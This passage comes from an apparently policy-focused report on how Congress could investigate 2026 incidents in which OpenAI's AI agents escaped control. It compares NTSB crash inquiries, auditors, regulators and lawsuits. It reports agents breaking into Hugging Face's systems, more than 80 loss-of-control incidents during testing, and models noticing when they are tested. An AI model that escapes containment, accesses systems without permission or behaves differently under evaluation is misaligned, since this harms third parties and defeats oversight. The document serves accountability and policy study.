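The delay is a more serious objection when people are in danger. If the employee believed that the model was escaping in customers' systems, the committee should report this the same day to the agencies that could act on it, which it could do without accusing anyone. If the committee had reason to think the company would delete its records, it should subpoena them before explaining the allegation. When prosecutors or courts are already examining the same events, the timing also depends on them.

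In most disputes about a past test, the added delay does little harm. Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing three weeks after he wrote to OpenAI, while the hearing in this example comes about nine weeks after the first letter. But Hawley could have gained some of the benefit of the longer schedule by waiting one more week, so that senators could read whatever OpenAI had sent by his deadline.

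## Who else can establish the facts, and should a committee wait for them?

To learn why an AI agent escaped, a committee needs someone who can read the developer's logs. After an airliner crashes in the United States, Congress can leave this work to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a permanent agency that sends its own investigators to the scene. No agency does this for AI. Several bodies could each do part of the job, and regulators and courts are already examining OpenAI's 2026 incidents. A committee can request more evidence because of these cases, but the company also has more reasons to say little.

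### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. It can subpoena evidence but cannot make rules or fine anyone. Airlines must report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. Other federal agencies can investigate, but the NTSB's investigation takes priority unless the Attorney General decides that someone may have caused the crash on purpose.

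The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only about 400 staff, so it borrows expertise through what it calls the party system. It invites organisations whose people or products were involved, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to supply technical staff. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, is always a party. Lawyers, insurers and people who represent victims' claims may not be parties. The parties help collect facts and can propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on it.

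Alaska Airlines flight 1282 is a good example. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight. A month later the NTSB published its preliminary finding that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing, but it gave no cause. In June 2025, 17 months after the accident, the board voted that the "probable cause" was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Investigators could use the panel and a factory photograph to establish that the bolts were missing, but to explain why, they had to interview workers and study how the factory recorded its repairs.

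Congress helped with this investigation. In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had still not named the 25 people on its door team. Boeing supplied the names after the hearing. The senators had made it embarrassing for Boeing to withhold them, and left it to the NTSB to work out who had omitted the bolts.

Parties also cannot disclose what they learn until the NTSB publishes it. When Boeing gave reporters unpublished details that June, the agency cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information.

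A federal statute forbids anyone to use the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can use the investigators' factual reports, but they need their own experts to argue about cause. This makes it somewhat safer for a company's engineers to cooperate, though it does not stop a regulator from imposing a fine or a prosecutor from bringing charges. RAND, a research institute that reviewed the board, warned in 2000 that parties expecting lawsuits still had a reason to steer the investigation.

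### What would carry over to AI

An AI investigator could copy much of this procedure. It could publish a chronology before trying to explain it, keep lawyers out of the technical team, and have the developer's engineers explain their own systems. Hugging Face would be an obvious party to an investigation of the July breach, because it has its own logs and little reason to protect OpenAI. The NTSB is not allowed to release cockpit recordings and publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript. An AI investigator could treat sensitive details of an attack the same way.

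AI investigators would have one advantage over the NTSB, which cannot repeat a flight with a pilot who died in the crash. An investigator with access to a model could give it the same task hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time to see when it tries to escape. Investigators would need to interpret the results with some caution, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

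Other parts of the system would not carry over without new laws. Airliner crashes are public, but an agent can escape inside a developer's network without anyone outside noticing. Airliners must carry recorders that meet a federal standard, but no such standard governs what an AI developer logs. The party system also works partly because airlines, manufacturers and unions have opposing interests and check one another's accounts. If an agent never left the developer's own computers, the developer might be the only party.

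The cause would also be harder to establish. An engineer can read the marks on a cracked metal part, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behavior. A 17-month investigation would probably end after the model had gone out of use, but a factual report after one month would be quick enough to be useful.

### Who can investigate AI incidents now

METR, whose president testified at the September hearing, is one of the two outside groups that examined OpenAI's records of the breach. It relies largely on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still needs OpenAI's permission to do much of its work on the company's systems.

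A company can attach conditions when it lets an outsider evaluate its model. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it saw confidential information, and in return OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this and said its other reports had not required such approval, but readers still could not tell whether the requirement had changed the report. A committee that relies on an outside evaluator should ask what the evaluator requested but did not get, and whether the company could veto any of the text.

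Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. In September a coalition of campaign groups had already told senators, in a letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy group, that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow", and had asked for compulsory, independent audits. Auditors chosen and paid by the company can still find real problems, as financial auditors do, but financial auditors work to legal standards and can face penalties for ignoring them.

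Governments also test AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel access. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The tests may be as good as before, but a committee would have to consider whether the White House could influence what the center examined or published. The UK's AI Security Institute, which is also part of a government department, tests leading models by agreement too. Both institutes are better placed to measure what a model can do than to find out what a company's managers knew at a particular time.

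California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, but the state can pass them to its legislature or to the federal government. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. Most categories of reportable incident require physical harm, so the law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

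The European Union's AI Office has the widest powers of these bodies. It can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, and it can test the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A panel of independent scientists advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. It can lead the office to evaluate the model, but it is not a finding against the company. Suspicion is a sensible standard for such a confidential step. No alert about the 2026 incidents seems to be public, and the rules may not cover unreleased models like the one OpenAI blamed.

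### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
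| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before a model's release | Bill from Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, blocking releases and limiting how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican |

The main difference for fact-finding is where the testers would be based and when they would start. Testing that begins only when a company wants to release a model could miss an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved an internal-only model. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally, so the evaluators might already have known the model and the people running it when the breach happened. But an agent can also escape during training or testing, before any decision about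 internal use, as OpenAI's did in May, so evaluators would need access to those stages too.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, and they see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. By their account, none of the proposals would create a body like the NTSB, whose main job is to explain what has already gone wrong. An evaluator inside a company might also be a poor choice to investigate an incident there, because the investigation might need to cover why the evaluator missed the warning signs.

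None of the three was law in early December, and any that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The House's record that year was not encouraging. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one that would have required incident reports and outside audits.

### What other investigators have found

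Congress has had no technology office of its own since 1995, so evidence from other investigators is especially valuable to it. Some of them have moved faster than Congress. Katherine Robertson, who was leading Alabama's investigation of OpenAI, said in September that state attorneys general had tools "a lot more agile" than policymaking in Congress (Knowles, 2026, *OpenAI has not turned over everything state sought in subpoena*). She was running for attorney general at the time, and OpenAI had not yet given Alabama everything the state had sought.

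California's experience supports her better. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

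This is close to the count that Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats had requested in August but not received. It is important evidence that July was not an exception. But the figure comes from a plaintiff's summary of a private answer, and "lost control" might cover anything from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to a break-in at another company. A committee could ask OpenAI for a list of the incidents it counted, with the date, model and consequences of each.

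The complaint also shows the limits of a subpoena. By the state's account, OpenAI sent "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If that is accurate, the state learned the number of incidents but little about them. The lawsuit may reveal more, because a judge can order a party to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

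California is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants give up the profits from them, and fine each defendant up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI organisations being sued would owe at most $400,000 in penalties between them, which is trivial for a company of that size. Courts sometimes count one violation for each misled customer instead, which could make the total enormous.

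Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. As Liu reported, LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, LASST could demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

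The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed that it had sent them subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios broke the story, relying on one unnamed person, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency planned to approach outside AI organisations next and to make senior executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

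A committee might not have to collect all of this again. The law that keeps the FTC's evidence confidential makes an exception for congressional committees, although the agency must tell the company if a committee asks for material the company has marked confidential. The FTC might still resist while its investigation is open. Its questions are also narrower than those of Congress. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, and a company that promised very little could pass that test.

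### Reasons to stay silent

American courts generally let each side in a lawsuit use the other's statements as evidence. If an OpenAI executive told a committee that the company should have stopped its tests in June, California and LASST could use that statement against the company. LASST filed its case the day before the Senate hearing that Sam Altman declined to attend. There is no evidence that the lawsuit influenced him, but few lawyers would want a client to answer senators' questions under oath the day after being sued.

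Voluntary disclosure carries the same risk. In its complaint, California calls OpenAI's public statements "self-serving" but bases much of its case on events the company disclosed. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. The NTSB's rule about lawsuits would only partly solve this problem, because it protects the board's report but not what a company says elsewhere.

A lawsuit does not legally excuse a witness from answering Congress. In the 1920s the oil magnate Harry Sinclair refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about his leases of government oil fields, partly because the government was already suing over them. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1929 and ruled that Congress keeps its power to demand information even when the answers might also be useful in court. Individuals can still refuse to incriminate themselves, though the court in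 a civil case may be able to hold their silence against them.

A committee can overcome that refusal by obtaining immunity for the witness, but this may ruin a prosecution. In July 1987 Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified on national television about secret arms sales to Iran and the diversion of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress had given him immunity, so prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had and avoided watching his testimony, to show that their case did not rely on it.

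A jury convicted North of three crimes in 1989. In *United States v. North* (1990), an appeals court set the convictions aside because other witnesses had watched him testify to Congress. His testimony might have refreshed their memories or changed what they said, and the trial judge had not checked their evidence line by line to rule this out. One important witness, Robert McFarlane, later said that North's testimony had influenced his own. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1991.

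An AI inquiry could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a committee gives a manager immunity and televises her account of why she restarted a test. Her colleagues would all watch it, including some who would be the main witnesses against her in any later trial. The Justice Department cannot veto immunity, and it can delay the court order by no more than 20 days. The committee could reduce the risk by questioning her in closed session and keeping the transcript secret. Immunity applies only in criminal cases, and the known actions against OpenAI are all civil. Granting it would therefore do little harm if prosecutors never became interested, but a committee may not know whether they will.

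A hearing can also prejudice a trial when nobody has immunity. In 1952 an appeals court reversed the conviction of Denis Delaney, a tax official in Boston, because a House subcommittee had held widely reported hearings about him after his indictment and the trial judge had not waited for the publicity to fade.

The British House of Commons tries to avoid such problems with its sub judice rule, under which members and committees do not discuss cases that are before a British court. The rule applies to a criminal case once someone is charged and to a civil case only once the court has made arrangements for the hearing, so it would not yet cover a newly filed lawsuit like California's. The Speaker or a committee's chair can waive the rule. It does not cover regulators' investigations or stop Parliament from passing laws.

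Congress has no comparable rule. A strict rule would be dangerous for AI inquiries, because a company facing several lawsuits could be exempt from congressional questions for years. The British version is narrow enough to avoid most of this problem.

### Wait, proceed or split the inquiry?

The best argument for waiting is that courts and regulators can test evidence properly, as the appeals board did in Thereza Imanishi-Kari's case. A committee that waits also avoids prejudicing a trial, and may receive much of its evidence already organized.

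A committee that waits for enforcement cases to finish could wait a long time, and the outcome would answer a different question from its own. FTC investigations often end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing, and California could settle too. If California loses, Congress will learn that the state failed to prove a breach of existing law, but not whether the law should be stricter or how often agents escape at other companies. Meanwhile, developers delete logs, employees change jobs, and Congress has three AI bills to consider.

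Given these arguments, a committee should start at once, but it should not do everything at once. It could divide the work roughly as the NTSB does. On the first day it would ask the developer to preserve its records, and it would tell prosecutors and regulators its plans so that they could warn it about witnesses they might need.

After about six weeks, the committee would publish a chronology that doesn't explain the events or assign blame. It would include a fact if the company's own records or two independent sources supported it. If the company disputed a fact, the committee would print the objection beside it. If disputed facts were left out, the company could keep the chronology empty by disputing every line.

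In the Hugging Face case, the chronology could record that about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. It could also include Hugging Face's statement that the agents accessed five customer datasets. It should leave the number of earlier incidents open until committee staff have seen the list behind California's figure.

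The committee should also leave open how OpenAI found out about the breach. In its August account, the company said its own monitoring had raised an alert on 19 July. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if the alert was too vague to understand. The two companies' messages from that week would probably settle the matter.

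The second stage would deal with causes, such as why the repairs in July failed and why the agents kept going when most already had the answers they needed. Outside engineers would do most of this work in private, and the committee would publish their conclusions with the company's reply. The committee would wait until then to consider whether particular people had behaved recklessly, and it could leave that to the courts if a trial was coming. Congress could legislate after the first or second stage, without waiting for a decision about blame.

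A fact can imply blame even when a report makes no accusation. When the NTSB reported in February 2024 that four bolts were missing from a Boeing aircraft, it didn't need to explain that this reflected badly on the company. Similarly, if a chronology recorded that a manager had opened an alert at 9.14 and restarted a test at 9.20, readers would conclude that the manager had disregarded the alert, even if it was one of hundreds that day. The committee should therefore send warning letters before it publishes, and include context that changes the meaning of an event.

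A British committee used a version of this approach after journalists at the *News of the World* hacked people's phones. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee questioned executives in public in 2011, while the police were still investigating. In its 2012 report it accused three of them of misleading Parliament, and the Commons' Privileges Committee later upheld the accusation against two. But the Culture Committee drew no conclusions about two former editors, Andy Coulson and Rebekah Brooks, because they might face trial. In 2014 a jury convicted Coulson of conspiring to hack phones and cleared Brooks of every charge.
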